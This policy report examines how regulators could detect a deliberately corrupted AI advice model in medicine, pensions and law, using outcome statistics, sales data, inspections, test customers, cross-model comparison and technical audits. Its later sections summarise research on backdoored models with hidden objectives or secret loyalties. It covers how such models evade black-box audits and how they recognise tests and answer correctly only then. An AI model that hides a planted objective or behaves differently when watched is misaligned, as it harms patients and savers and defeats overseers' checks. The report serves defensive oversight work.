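Sentinel links records that insurers and health systems already hold, such as diagnoses, hospital stays and dispensed medicines. These organizations keep the records on their own computers in a common format. The FDA's analysts write a program that defines the medicine, the harm, the follow-up period and the comparison group. Each organization runs the program on its own data and sends back summary results, which the analysts combine. The Clinical Practice Research Datalink, run by Britain's medicines regulator, has a similar purpose. It holds family doctors' records and links many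 of them to hospital data.

The method can correct an impression left by reports, as an early use shows. After the blood thinner dabigatran came on the US market in 2010, the FDA received many reports of serious bleeding. Analysts used a pilot version of Sentinel to compare new users of dabigatran with new users of warfarin, the older alternative. Bleeding did not appear to be more frequent with dabigatran. Doctors had probably reported more cases because the drug was new.

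The same approach could work on AI advice. In the running example, doctors ask about the two drugs for 100 patients a month, and the wrong answers cause serious harm to an extra 1.75 of them. Suppose 1% of these patients would suffer the same kind of harm anyway. The rate then rises from 1% to 2.75%. The usual formula for the number of people needed in each group is:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

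Here p₁ and p₂ are the two harm rates, z₁ = 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and z₂ = 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the test's "power"). The formula gives about 940 people in each group, so at 100 a month the analysts would need nine to ten months. In that time the model would seriously harm about 16 people, compared with about 100 during the average wait for an adverse event report that names the model.

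The calculation assumes that somebody has already chosen the two drugs to study. A regulator with no particular topic in mind would have to screen many. Testing 500 harmless topics at the 5% level would produce about 25 false alarms. The usual remedy is to divide the 5% by 500, which gives a threshold of 0.01%. The analysts would then need about 2,700 people per group, or 27 months of data.

Unlike a drug regulator, an AI regulator can question the product, so it could instead keep the 5% threshold and accept the false alarms. About half of these would concern topics where harm was unusually low and could be set aside, leaving 12 or 13 false leads along with the real one. Reviewers could ask the model six questions on each, as in the targeted tests described earlier, and read all the answers in about a day. The regulator would then have a good chance of finding the fault in nine to ten months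 instead of 27.

### Records and comparison groups

Most hospitals cannot run either version of this study today, because both require records of who received which advice from which version of the model, and a comparable group of people who did not receive that advice.

Sentinel's data can show that a patient received both drugs and later went to hospital, but not that a language model had told the doctor the combination was safe. Without that link, analysts might compare patients at hospitals that use the product with patients at hospitals that don't. If only one in ten patients at the hospitals using it had a doctor who asked the model about the combination, the apparent harm rate there would rise from 1% to just 1.175%. The analysts would need about 55,000 people per group to detect that difference. Even with ten times as many patients to count each month, that would take 55 months.

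The model version matters for a similar reason. If half the patients in the exposed group received advice from an earlier, sound version, the number needed would rise from 940 to about 2,900.

Choosing the comparison group is harder. Doctors who ask about an interaction may have sicker patients than those who don't, and sicker patients suffer more harm whatever the advice. It would be better to compare them with patients whose doctors asked another developer's model about the same drugs. Analysts could also use the period before the product launched as a baseline, which drift monitoring lacks, but they would have to allow for anything else that changed at the same time.

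Analysts may be able to use the corrupted model's own correct answers as a comparison, because it answers correctly 30% of the time. A program could sort the logged answers into "safe to combine" and "dangerous to combine" without knowing which is right. If chance alone determines which answer a doctor gets, the two groups of patients should be alike in other respects. Serious harm would affect 3.5% of patients whose doctors were told "safe" and 1% of those whose doctors were told "dangerous", and analysts would need about ten months to detect the difference. The comparison fails if the wrong answer depends on the type of patient or doctor, because the two groups would then differ from the start.

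### Decisions as an earlier signal

Most patients who take both drugs are not seriously harmed, so counting injuries is a slower way to find bad advice than counting prescriptions. If doctors in the running example prescribe both drugs to 35% of patients when the suspect model advises them, compared with 5% when a sound model does, analysts would need only about 24 patients per group to detect the difference.

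| What analysts compare | Rates | People per group | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious harm, one chosen topic | 1% and 2.75% | 940 | 9–10 months |
| Serious harm, screen of 500 topics at the 0.0001 threshold | 1% and 2.75% | 2,700 | 27 months |
| Serious harm, when pharmacists stop most of the prescriptions | 1% and 1.35% | 14,900 | 12 years |
| Prescriptions for both drugs, one chosen topic | 5% and 35% | 24 | About a week |

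The third row uses the earlier case in which a pharmacist with a separate database reduces the number of patients who take both drugs from 35 to seven a month. A study of injuries then has almost no chance of detecting the bad advice, because so few people are hurt. The doctors' prescriptions still show the effect of the advice, but analysts need the original prescribing records to see it, because insurers' claims usually show only what the pharmacy dispensed.

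Prescriptions are useful evidence here because experts already know the combination is dangerous. If the model instead favored one legitimate treatment over another, a change in prescribing might reflect good advice, and only the patients' health would show which treatment was better. A regulator could therefore use prescriptions to look for known dangers and reserve the slower studies of harm for questions experts haven't settled.

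### Sales data in finance

Britain's Consumer Duty, in force since July 2023, already requires financial firms to monitor whether retail customers receive good outcomes and to look for groups of customers who do worse than others. Each firm's board must review the results at least once a year.

Whether that monitoring detected the financial twin would depend on how detailed it was. A report of average returns would probably not reveal the fault, because half a percentage point is small compared with the market's usual movement in a year. Complaints and satisfaction scores would look normal too. But the provider knows which fund every customer bought and what it charges. If 70% of the savers who used the AI model chose the costlier fund, compared with 50% of similar savers who had other advice, the provider would need only about 90 people in each group to detect the difference.

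The firm therefore has much better data than a hospital, and mainly needs to record which customers used which model. Its incentives are less favourable to detection. If a supplier had tampered with the model, the provider would have good reason to investigate once it saw the figures, but it would also be earning the higher fee. A provider that had corrupted its own model could report the average charge for all customers and leave out the comparison.

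The FCA could make that comparison itself, since it already collects detailed sales data on some products, including mortgages. For this purpose, the data would have to include the fund, its charge and the AI product involved. US regulators can use the Consolidated Audit Trail to follow orders in listed shares and options, but it doesn't cover purchases of ordinary mutual funds or record who gave the advice.

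Neither regulator would see much if the saver followed a general chatbot's advice and bought the fund directly, because the provider's data would show the purchase as the customer's own choice. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) warns that whoever owns the AI layer between customers and firms may influence which products customers see and how those products are ranked. A corrupted chatbot would have this influence, and a provider that noticed unusually strong sales of its costlier fund might welcome them and not investigate.

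### Missing outcome data in law

No legal regulator in Britain or the United States appears to have a system comparable to Sentinel or the Consumer Duty's outcome monitoring. The Ministry of Justice publishes regular statistics on civil cases in England and Wales, but they don't show whether a claimant had legal advice from a particular AI product, or whether a wrong date caused the claim to fail. Insurers know more about lawyers' mistakes. The American Bar Association has periodically published an analysis of malpractice claims by type of error, including missed deadlines, but it is far too slow and general to identify one model.

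Counting rejected claims would help regulators detect a model that gives wrong advice about a legal deadline. Suppose courts normally reject 20 claims of the affected type each month because they are late, and the model's advice adds seven a month. A court service that counted rejections by reason and type of claim would need about four months to distinguish the rise from chance. It would also have figures from before the model's release. A change in the law could cause the same rise, so the count alone wouldn't show that a model was responsible, but the regulator would know which deadline to ask AI products about.

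The count would still leave out everyone who gave up before filing a claim.

### Pooling evidence from firms that share a model

The calculations so far have been for a single product with 100 askers a month. Suppose instead that ten hospital groups each have a separate product built on the same corrupted foundation model, and each product has ten askers a month. Each group alone would need 94 months, or nearly eight years, to collect 940 patients, but the ten groups could reach that number in nine to ten months by pooling their data.

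To combine the evidence, somebody has to know that the ten products share a model. The FDA's idea of a voluntary "Foundation Model Device Master File" could help. A model's developer would give the FDA confidential information, and device makers could refer to it in their own applications with the developer's permission. Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA's approach to generative AI* (2026) compares this to the way a manufacturer of drug capsules can disclose a secret recipe to the FDA without showing it to the drug companies that buy the capsules.

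Innolitics lists what the FDA would like such a file to contain, including the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, its known failures in health care, a commitment to give notice of updates, and whether audit logs are available. The file would be weak evidence that a model is sound, because a developer that had corrupted its model would also write the file, and an honest developer might not know that an outsider had poisoned a tiny part of its training data. The file is more useful for surveillance, because it links the products that use the model. If ten device makers refer to the same file, the FDA can group their adverse event reports, review samples and patient outcomes, even though the makers never see each other's data.

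The scheme is voluntary, which is a serious limitation. According to Innolitics, the FDA acknowledges that model developers have "limited incentive to disclose". The agency could get the most important fact more simply by requiring every device maker to state which foundation model and version it uses. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA is also asking how device makers should detect changes to models they don't control. Covington mentions contracts and technical controls as possible answers. A contract that required the supplier to announce every new version would also give analysts the dates they need to separate outcomes by version.

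In his review, Mills warns that widespread reliance on similar models in British finance could create common points of failure, so supervisors should look beyond individual firms. He recommends an "Agentic Supervisory Model", in which AI tools help human supervisors at the FCA find patterns and emerging harms that no single firm can see. He also recommends stronger coordination and oversight of the whole system. The FCA's board and executives will decide whether to adopt either recommendation.

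This would suit the financial twin well. Ten pension providers might each see a modest preference for their own more expensive fund and attribute it to local marketing. A supervisor with data from all ten could notice that the preference appeared only where firms used one particular model. But the FCA would need sales data in a common format and a list of the models that firms use. Its own AI tools should also not depend on the model they are checking. Each firm could run the same query and return only totals, as in Sentinel, which would reduce the privacy problem.

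Pooling is less useful statistically if nearly every firm uses the corrupted model, because few people unexposed to it are left for comparison. Supervisors may then have to rely on records from before the model's release.

In November 2024, members of an FDA advisory committee suggested periodically reviewing chat transcripts and creating a central database of errors, according to RAPS. The database would at least bring together wrong answers that several hospitals had each dismissed as a glitch, if the entries named the underlying model.

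### Who should do the monitoring

In late 2025, the FDA asked how to measure the performance of AI devices in use, and device makers and hospitals gave opposing answers. According to MedTech Dive, AdvaMed, which represents device makers, argued that existing quality rules provide "robust mechanisms" for surveillance and that duplicate requirements could harm safety and innovation. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association suggested that "locked" models, which don't change on their own after release, might need no post-market monitoring.

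That suggestion is reasonable if drift is the main concern. It works poorly for a corrupted model, because a locked model with a hidden fault will keep giving the same wrong advice for as long as it is on sale. The existing controls that AdvaMed defends also depend on the manufacturer wanting to find the fault.

In a letter to the FDA, the American Hospital Association (AHA, 2025) supported new duties for manufacturers, ranging from periodic revalidation to continuous surveillance depending on the risk. It also proposed adding AI-specific details, such as the stability of the algorithm, to adverse event forms. The association argued that hospitals often can't see how a model works, and that rural hospitals in particular may lack the staff to monitor one. Provider groups made a similar case in their comments on the 2026 paper, asking the FDA to hold developers responsible because developers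 are best equipped to evaluate the tools (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*).

The hospitals have the stronger case on the need for monitoring, but their proposal has a large gap, because the association wanted the FDA to confirm that the new standards would not apply to clinical decision-support tools outside the device definition. The drug interaction model in the running example could well be such a tool. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) takes a similar position on scope and asks the FDA to decide whether each software function is legally a device before applying any new framework.

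Hospitals hold the records of what doctors prescribed and what happened to patients, which developers usually don't have. Hospitals are right that a small clinic can't be expected to audit a language model. But if the FDA leaves all surveillance to developers, they will mostly monitor outputs, because they usually lack data on outcomes. A developer that corrupted its own model would then be the only party looking for the fault. Hospitals could instead record the model's advice and version, and an independent body could link those records to patient outcomes.

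Dan Noyes, a health-care AI strategist who lives with a chronic condition, asked for patients to be told how AI is involved in their care and when a model changes (MedTech Dive). Recording this in the patient's file would also give analysts much of the information they need to connect an injury with the AI's answer that led to it.

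## Regulators' examinations, model validation and test customers

Regulators can also look for faults without waiting for a complaint. Examiners can visit a bank, a device maker or a law firm, demand documents and question staff. They mostly inspect how a firm controls its advice and seldom check whether the advice is right. The main exception is the use of test customers, who pose as clients to see what they are told.

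### What financial examiners ask about AI

According to The Daily Record's *Bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (2026), US bank examiners ask banks to map where they use AI in higher-risk areas such as lending and sanctions screening. They also ask what data the AI can reach, how the bank oversees its vendors, who has authority to intervene, and whether there is a "kill switch". One of the article's unnamed sources said AI now comes up in every bank examination. None of these sources mentioned a check on whether the AI's answers were correct.

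State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that in September the agencies' umbrella group published questions, documents and risk tiers for examiners.

Examiners of brokers and investment advisers see more of the advice itself because they read a sample of client files. In 2021 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reported on examinations of firms that gave automated investment advice. Nearly all the firms received a letter listing deficiencies, and some had not tested whether their platform's advice matched clients' objectives. An examiner who asked for such tests could expose a careless firm, but the corrupted pension model would pass them, as it would pass a suitability review.

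### How banks validate a model

Banks list, test, challenge and monitor the models they rely on, a practice called model risk management. For 15 years the American standard was SR 11-7, the *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* issued in 2011 by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. Three methods from model risk management could help find a deliberate fault.

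The first is independent or "effective" challenge, in which informed people who did not build the model look for its weaknesses. Under SR 11-7, issued in 2011, they needed a reason to find faults, the skill to find them, and enough influence to get the model changed. The guidance also warned that people who use a model are less likely to question results that benefit them. In the pension example, a sales team has no reason to question a model that sends savers to the more expensive fund.

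Banks also compare a model's predictions with what happened. Suppose a credit model predicts that 3% of 10,000 borrowers will default. If 500 default instead of 300, the bank can see that the model is wrong. But if the fault affects only 100 borrowers of one type, and 15 of them default instead of three, the total rises only to 312. That is well within normal chance variation, so the bank will notice only if it checks that type of borrower separately. Pension advice is even harder to check this way, because "choose this fund" is not a prediction that later events can prove wrong.

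The third method, comparison with a second model, suits advice better because two models can answer the same question even when nobody yet knows the outcome.

### The replacement of SR 11-7

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, with a new version, SR 26-2. A footnote in SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, and agentic AI that acts on a user's behalf, as "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks are to choose controls for these systems through their general risk management. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) describes several other changes.

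| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |
| Banks for which it is most relevant | $1 billion or more in assets | More than $30 billion in assets |
| Independence of validators | Detailed treatment of reporting lines, pay and authority | Challengers need "sufficient independence", but rigor matters more than organizational structure |
| Comparison with other models | Specific procedures | One possible way to assess a model's design |

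The exclusion removed less than it might seem, because SR 11-7 covered only models with quantitative output and was never a good fit for an AI model that advises savers in sentences. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, argues that applying the old guidance rigidly to language models was slowing careful deployment. It supports removing a framework that doesn't fit, but calls it risky to put nothing in its place.

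The weaker emphasis on independence is a greater concern when faults are deliberate. A careful colleague of the model's developer can find an honest mistake, but if the developer planted the fault, the colleague may be under pressure not to report it or may have helped plant it.

SR 26-2 also states that banks will not face supervisory criticism for failing to follow it, although regulators can still act on violations of law and on unsafe practices. In October, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to scrap other recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticize banks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

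OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the April change, said the agencies planned to ask for public input "in the near future" on banks' use of AI, including generative AI. They do not appear to have done so by early December.

The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November with a framework for its own examiners. The OCC (2026) calls the technology "super intelligence", following a recent executive order, and lists 16 areas that examiners may consider, including testing, vendors and independent challenge. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), monitoring may cover "low-frequency events that could cause material harm" as well as average performance. An examiner could use that wording to ask a bank for error rates on each subject instead of one overall score. But the bank would not be obliged to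 have these figures, because the framework sets no requirements and banks are not expected to assess themselves against it, as Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) explains.

Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority defines a model more broadly, to include systems with qualitative output, but its principles apply only to banks that have permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements.

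### FINRA's suggestions for brokers

In its 2026 report, FINRA suggests that brokers store the prompts and outputs of generative AI, track which version of a model they used and when, and have people review the outputs regularly for errors or bias. Most hospitals lack such records. A broker that kept them could see whether recommendations of a costlier fund began to rise on the day a supplier changed its model.

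FINRA presents these steps as things firms "may want to consider", so a broker that keeps no record of model versions doesn't break a rule for that reason alone. But FINRA's Rule 3110 requires brokers to have a reasonably designed system of supervision, whatever technology they use. A broker that let an AI model recommend funds without ever checking its answers would have trouble meeting that standard. Federal rules also require brokers to keep their written communications with customers, which probably include a chatbot's answers.

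FINRA found that brokers mainly use generative AI to summarize documents and extract information from them. A corrupted model could do harm in this role too, for example by leaving the annual charge out of its summary of one fund. A human adviser might then recommend that fund in good faith, and the firm's log of conversations with customers would not include the model's summary.

### Inspections of device makers

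An FDA inspector visits a device maker to examine its quality system, which is its procedures for designing products, handling complaints and correcting faults. Since February 2026 the American rules have incorporated ISO 13485, the international standard for these systems. The inspector compares the company's records with its procedures and lists any serious departures. For an AI product, the records should cover the test plan, the test results and the approval of each new version.

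If a rogue employee had corrupted the drug interaction model, the inspector might find a round of training that nobody had approved. But the records would probably include an approval and good test results if the company itself was responsible. An inspector would not normally ask the model about drugs. The FDA also usually announces routine inspections of device makers in advance.

European notified bodies must audit the makers of most higher-risk medical devices at least once a year. They must also make unannounced visits at least once every five years, a practice that Europe strengthened after the PIP breast implant fraud. During these visits, the auditors test a sample of products against the technical documentation.

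Unannounced inspections are less effective for AI models than for factories, because a company can switch a model in seconds but cannot replace a warehouse full of implants after auditors arrive. Auditors could check for a switch by computing a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, for the model that customers are using and comparing it with the hash of the model that passed the original tests. A match would rule out a switch after approval. The hashes would still match if the approved model was already corrupted, so the auditors would also need to test it with their own private questions.

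### Licensing AI law firms

A legal regulator has its best opportunity to set conditions before a firm opens. When the SRA authorised Garfield.Law in 2025, it examined how the firm would check the quality of its work, protect confidential information and avoid conflicts of interest. It also reported these safeguards:

- The system cannot propose case law, which the SRA considers a high-risk area for language models.
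- It takes a step only when the client has approved it.
- The firm monitors claims more closely during the launch phase.
- Named solicitors are responsible for everything the system produces.

Of these safeguards, the ban on case law protects best against a hidden fault, because it removes a whole subject where a trigger could exist. Client approval adds much less, because a small business that wants to recover a debt can confirm the amount and the debtor's name but usually can't tell whether a filing deadline is correct.

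Close monitoring at launch would catch common faults but could miss rare ones. If the corrupted advice affects one claim in 500 and lawyers check the first 300, there is about a 55% chance that none of those 300 is affected. Whoever corrupted the model could also make the trigger depend on the date, so that the wrong advice began only after the launch phase.

LawFairy, authorised in 2026, relies mainly on fixed immigration rules. Its head of commercial told Thomas that the system flags cases for human input when they require judgement, such as about a person's credibility. Sönke Lund of the International Bar Association says this design makes results reproducible and traceable to a degree that human lawyers cannot guarantee. A regulator could read the rules and check them against the law, which nobody can do with a language model. Lund also warns that such a system may not recognise when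 the facts call for an exception missing from its rules. Someone could corrupt the system by removing an exception, but comparing the rules with the statute would reveal the omission.

### Test customers

In 2012 the Financial Services Authority, the FCA's predecessor, sent test customers to six large retail banking firms to ask for investment advice. Advisers gave unsuitable advice in 11% of the 231 visits. In another 15% they did not collect enough information to know whether their advice was suitable. The FCA fined one of the firms, Santander UK, £12.4 million in 2014 after a follow-up investigation.

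Australia's securities regulator recruited real people who were already looking for retirement advice, and an expert panel graded the advice they received. In results published in 2012, the panel rated 39% of the 64 pieces of advice as poor and only two as good. Yet 86% of the clients thought they had received good advice, which helps explain why regulators learn so little about this kind of harm from complaints.

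The test closest to the pension example was an academic study, *The Market for Financial Advice* (2012). Sendhil Mullainathan, Markus Noeth and Antoinette Schoar sent trained testers on nearly 300 visits to advisers in the Boston area. Some testers said they already held a diversified portfolio of low-cost index funds, and advisers tended to steer them towards actively managed funds with higher fees. The researchers could detect this pattern because they had decided in advance what each tester would own and say.

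Legal regulators have used the method too. In a 2011 study backed by several bodies, including the SRA, experts assessed about 100 wills bought by real customers and failed more than one in five.

No financial regulator appears to have published results from sending test customers to a language model, but this should be much cheaper than sending them to human advisers. A human test customer needs an appointment, a cover story and an hour with the adviser, while a program can invent 500 customers, each with a different problem, and put their questions to a model in one night. The program could cover the list of 500 risky topics described earlier and check the model's answers against a drug interaction database or a table of deadlines, so that people would read only the suspicious ones.

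In suitability review, clients' needs differ, so the reviewer can't tell which fund an honest model would have chosen. Automated test customers also solve this problem. A tester can invent 100 savers with the same age, income and attitude to risk, and vary only unimportant details such as their names. If two funds are equivalent except for cost, an honest model has no good reason to prefer the costlier one. Even a model that chose at random would recommend the costlier fund to 70 or more of the 100 savers in fewer than one test in 10,000.

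A regulator may find it harder to get access to a product than to write the test questions. A pension app checks a new customer's identity, and a medical product may admit only licensed doctors. The regulator would need either legal power to open test accounts or, as in Australia, volunteers who are real users. If it asked the firm for special access instead, the firm would know which questions were tests.

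### If the model or firm recognizes the test

A firm could identify test customers by their internet address or payment card, or because one account asked 3,000 neatly worded questions in a night. It could then send their questions to an uncorrupted model, much as Volkswagen's cars ran more cleanly during emissions tests. An outsider who corrupted the model couldn't redirect questions this way, but the model itself may answer differently when the wording suggests a test. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), by Joe Needham and colleagues, found that leading models could distinguish test conversations from real ones far better than chance, though less well than people could.

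In the running example, suppose the model recognizes 90% of tests and answers those correctly. An expert's chance of catching the fault falls from 42% to 4.2% with one answer about the two drugs, and from 96% to 23% with six. The expert would need 70 answers on each topic, or 35,000 for a list of 500 topics. If the model recognized every test, no number of answers would be enough.

Testers can make recognition harder by spreading their questions over several weeks and many accounts, and by including the spelling mistakes and irrelevant details of real requests. Reusing real questions is better still. A hospital could take 50 logged questions about the two drugs, remove anything that identifies the patient, and let the regulator ask them again. Suppose the model had wrongly called the combination safe in 35 of its answers to doctors but in only four of its answers to the regulator. Provided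 the model's version had not changed in the meantime, errors that mostly disappeared when it appeared to be under test would be much harder to explain innocently than errors in both settings, which outdated training data could cause.

The comparison requires logs that the suspected party cannot edit, so the hospital should keep its own copy if the developer might be responsible.

### Comparing the model with a second one

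A program can send the same question to two models and record whether their conclusions differ. Neither model has to classify answers as malicious, and experts don't need to read any answers until the models disagree unusually often on a topic.

Suppose two sound models disagree on 5% of drug questions, because of ordinary errors and differences of judgement. If a program asks both the same 20 varied questions on a topic, it should find about one disagreement. Seven or more would occur by chance on only about one topic in 30,000, so the program could use seven as its threshold.

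The suspect model calls the dangerous combination safe 70% of the time. If an independent second model does so 1% of the time, the two will disagree on about 14 of the 20 questions, and the program will almost certainly flag the topic. Testing 500 topics would take 10,000 questions per model. The program could cover 50,000 topics with a million questions per model, and about two false alarms would be expected. The actual number of false alarms would be higher, since honest disagreements cluster in difficult subjects. A reviewer would look up the correct answer for each flagged topic, because a disagreement does not show which model is wrong.

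The method becomes unreliable if the second model is built on the same corrupted foundation model.

| Second model | How the wrong answers arise | Disagreements expected in 20 questions on the two drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | By chance, 70% of the time | 14 |
| Same foundation model | By chance, 70% of the time in each model | 8 |
| Same foundation model | The same 14 questions mislead both models | 0 |
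| Same foundation model | Both models are wrong every time | 0 |

In the second row, the program would still flag the topic about 80% of the time, because each model contradicts itself. But a tester who treated the more common answer as correct would conclude that the drugs were safe to combine. Adding a third product built on the same foundation model would make that wrong conclusion look even better supported. In the last two rows, the models give the same answer to every question, so the program flags nothing.

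Two models from different companies can also share a fault. Developers often draw on the same public text, which an attacker could poison, as Alber and colleagues did in a simulation. A company may also train its model on answers from another company's model and so copy the error. SR 26-2 calls the general problem aggregate risk, which arises when several models rely on common data or methods. A regulator choosing a second model should ask what it is built on and where its training data came from. A drug interaction database or a rule-based legal system is often a better comparison because it doesn't learn from the shared public text.

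In the pension example, the test has to count which fund each model chose when they disagreed, because the number of disagreements alone won't expose the corrupted model. Suppose a sound second model recommends each of the two funds half the time. It will disagree with another sound model about roughly 50 of 100 savers, and with the corrupted model about just as many, even though the corrupted model chooses the more expensive fund 70% of the time. But the corrupted model will have chosen the more expensive fund in about 35 of those 50 disagreements, compared with about 25 for a sound model. A split that uneven would happen by chance less than once in 100 comparisons.

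Honest financial advisers can also differ widely. FINRA's 2016 report on digital investment advice included a comparison of the portfolios that seven automated services proposed for the same hypothetical 27-year-old saving for retirement. The proposed share of equities ranged from 51% to 90%. An outlier may therefore reflect a cautious design rather than deliberately wrong advice.

A case involving the US broker Charles Schwab shows that comparing one adviser's advice with another's can reveal little about motive. From 2015 to 2018, Schwab's automated adviser kept between 6% and about 29% of each client's portfolio in cash, and Schwab's bank earned money by lending it out. The cash holdings were public, so anyone could compare them with a competitor's. The SEC alleged that Schwab misled clients about the reason for them, when its own data showed that the cash would leave clients worse off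 under most market conditions. In 2022, three Schwab companies agreed to pay $187 million without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

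## Technical audits of the model

Examiners and test customers see a firm's records and its model's answers. A technical audit can also examine the model itself and the text it learned from. Researchers have developed such audits to look for behaviour that direct questions to the model do not reveal. They usually test these methods on models in which colleagues have planted a fault.

### What auditors can see

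In a black-box audit, auditors see only the model's answers. In a white-box audit, they can also inspect its weights (the billions of numbers set during training) and its activations (the numbers it computes while processing a particular question). Some methods also need the training data, or a trusted model for comparison.

| Access | What auditors can do | Who usually has this access |
|---|---|---|
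| Answers only | Ask questions, varying the wording and the apparent user | Anyone with an account |
| Answers, with control over the format | Write the opening words of an answer, or have the model write the user's side of the conversation | The developer and some business customers |
| Fine-tuning | Train a copy on chosen examples and measure how readily it learns them | The developer and some business customers |
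| Weights and activations | Compare the model with another, or translate its internal state into words | The developer, or anyone if the weights are public |
| Training data | Search for false or one-sided examples | Whoever did the training |

A pension provider that rents a model over the internet usually gets little besides the model's answers. If the provider fine-tuned the model, it also has the data for that last stage of training.

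### Anthropic's blind exercise

In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, in which four teams investigated a model without knowing how it had been trained or what was wrong with it. Its hidden objective was to exploit flaws in the automated graders that developers use during training. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) notes that three of the four teams detected the objective. Those three had access to the model's weights and training data. The fourth team, which could only question the model, did not detect the objective.

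The successful teams searched the training data, prompted the model in unusual ways and used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features that people can label. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that direct questioning in that study succeeded 0% of the time under realistic conditions.

The exercise is good evidence that a determined team with full access can find a hidden objective. It is weaker evidence about the value of access, because only one team lacked it. Even if access made no difference and one of the four teams was bound to fail, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team without access. The objective also affected answers on many subjects, so the teams had more chances to notice it than they would with a fault confined to two drugs.

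### Fifty-six models and an automated investigator

AuditBench, released in February 2026, repeats this kind of exercise on a larger scale. It has 56 models, four for each of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. All had further training that discouraged them from disclosing the behaviour. The investigator is an AI agent that questions a model, submits ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and succeeds if any guess is right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times on each model with each set of tools.

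| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing a plain text, with prompts from a second AI | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with prompts from a second AI | 53.2% |
| Completing an answer whose opening the auditor wrote, with prompts from a second AI | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques, with the investigator writing its own prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
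| Conversations from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| "Honesty steering", which alters activations to make answers more truthful | 22.3% |

The best tools were black-box, and they helped only when a second AI model generated a wide variety of prompts. White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by nearly four percentage points on models with the stronger training against disclosure.

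The investigator's success depended heavily on how the model had been trained. Averaged across all the tools, it succeeded 51.3% of the time on models that had learned from documents describing the behaviour and had the weaker training against disclosure, but 22.2% of the time on models that had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training. On those harder models, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A company that corrupted its own model would probably train it on example answers, as Yang and colleagues did in their medical experiments, so the lower figure is the better guide for a regulator.

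In one of the 14 behaviours, the model gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. This trigger is much like the ones this report is about. The investigator rarely found the behaviour through ordinary chat, and none of the white-box tools helped. But when the investigator used a tool that has the model write the user's messages, the model produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The investigator followed this up and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another, both of which had the weaker training against disclosure. In the running example, an auditor might have a medical model write hundreds of doctors' questions and check whether two drugs come up unusually often. Most hospital products would not allow this, because they fix the conversation format.

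The investigator also failed to use good evidence. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, it never used it. With another model, a sparse autoencoder pointed to the input format of programming contests, but the investigator didn't work out that the model was faking solutions to impossible coding problems. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that it is hard to think of the right hypothesis, even though checking one is easy. The investigator ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a stronger one would probably use the tools better.

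### Models that secretly favour someone

Lamerton and Roger's study, from May 2026, is closer to the problem of a corrupted advice model, because the fault benefits someone in particular. Their models encouraged users to take extreme action that would help one politician, but only if the user had already expressed extreme views that suited them. The models behaved normally in other conversations.

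The auditors worked at five levels of knowledge:

1. They knew only that a model can have a hidden objective.
2. They also knew that it might be secretly loyal to someone.
3. They also knew what kind of conversation would bring out the behaviour.
4. They knew whom the model favoured, but not what brought out the behaviour.
5. They knew both.

Five fixed black-box techniques were tried at each level, including direct questions and writing the start of the model's answer. Each test of one technique on one model consisted of 30 answers. At levels 1 to 3, the techniques detected nothing in 3,150 answers across seven models.

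At level 4, the best detection rate was 17% (five of 30 answers), from direct questions to a medium-sized model. With so few answers, the true rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 34%. At 17%, an auditor who asked 17 independent questions would have about a 95% chance of at least one detection. The untampered models produced no false alarms in these tests.

Three of the seven models were trained on data in which only a small minority of examples were harmful. On those models, no technique exceeded one answer in 30 at level 4, even though the auditor knew the beneficiary. The level 5 results also needed careful reading, because when Petri, the automated auditor, held 20 conversations with each model, the smallest untampered model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of them.

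Lamerton and Roger dealt with such false leads by repeating the level 5 tests on one model with four other politicians in place of the real beneficiary. The fixed techniques detected the behaviour in 18% of answers for the real beneficiary and in 4% to 8% for the others. A regulator could do the same with two drug makers or two pension funds. But each combination of beneficiary and trigger needs its own set of conversations, so the number of plausible candidates has to be small.

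### Inspecting the training data

Lamerton and Roger also had an AI model read random samples of 100 training conversations and rate how worrying each one was, from 1 to 5.

| Harmful share of the training data | Conversations rated 5 | Of these, actually harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

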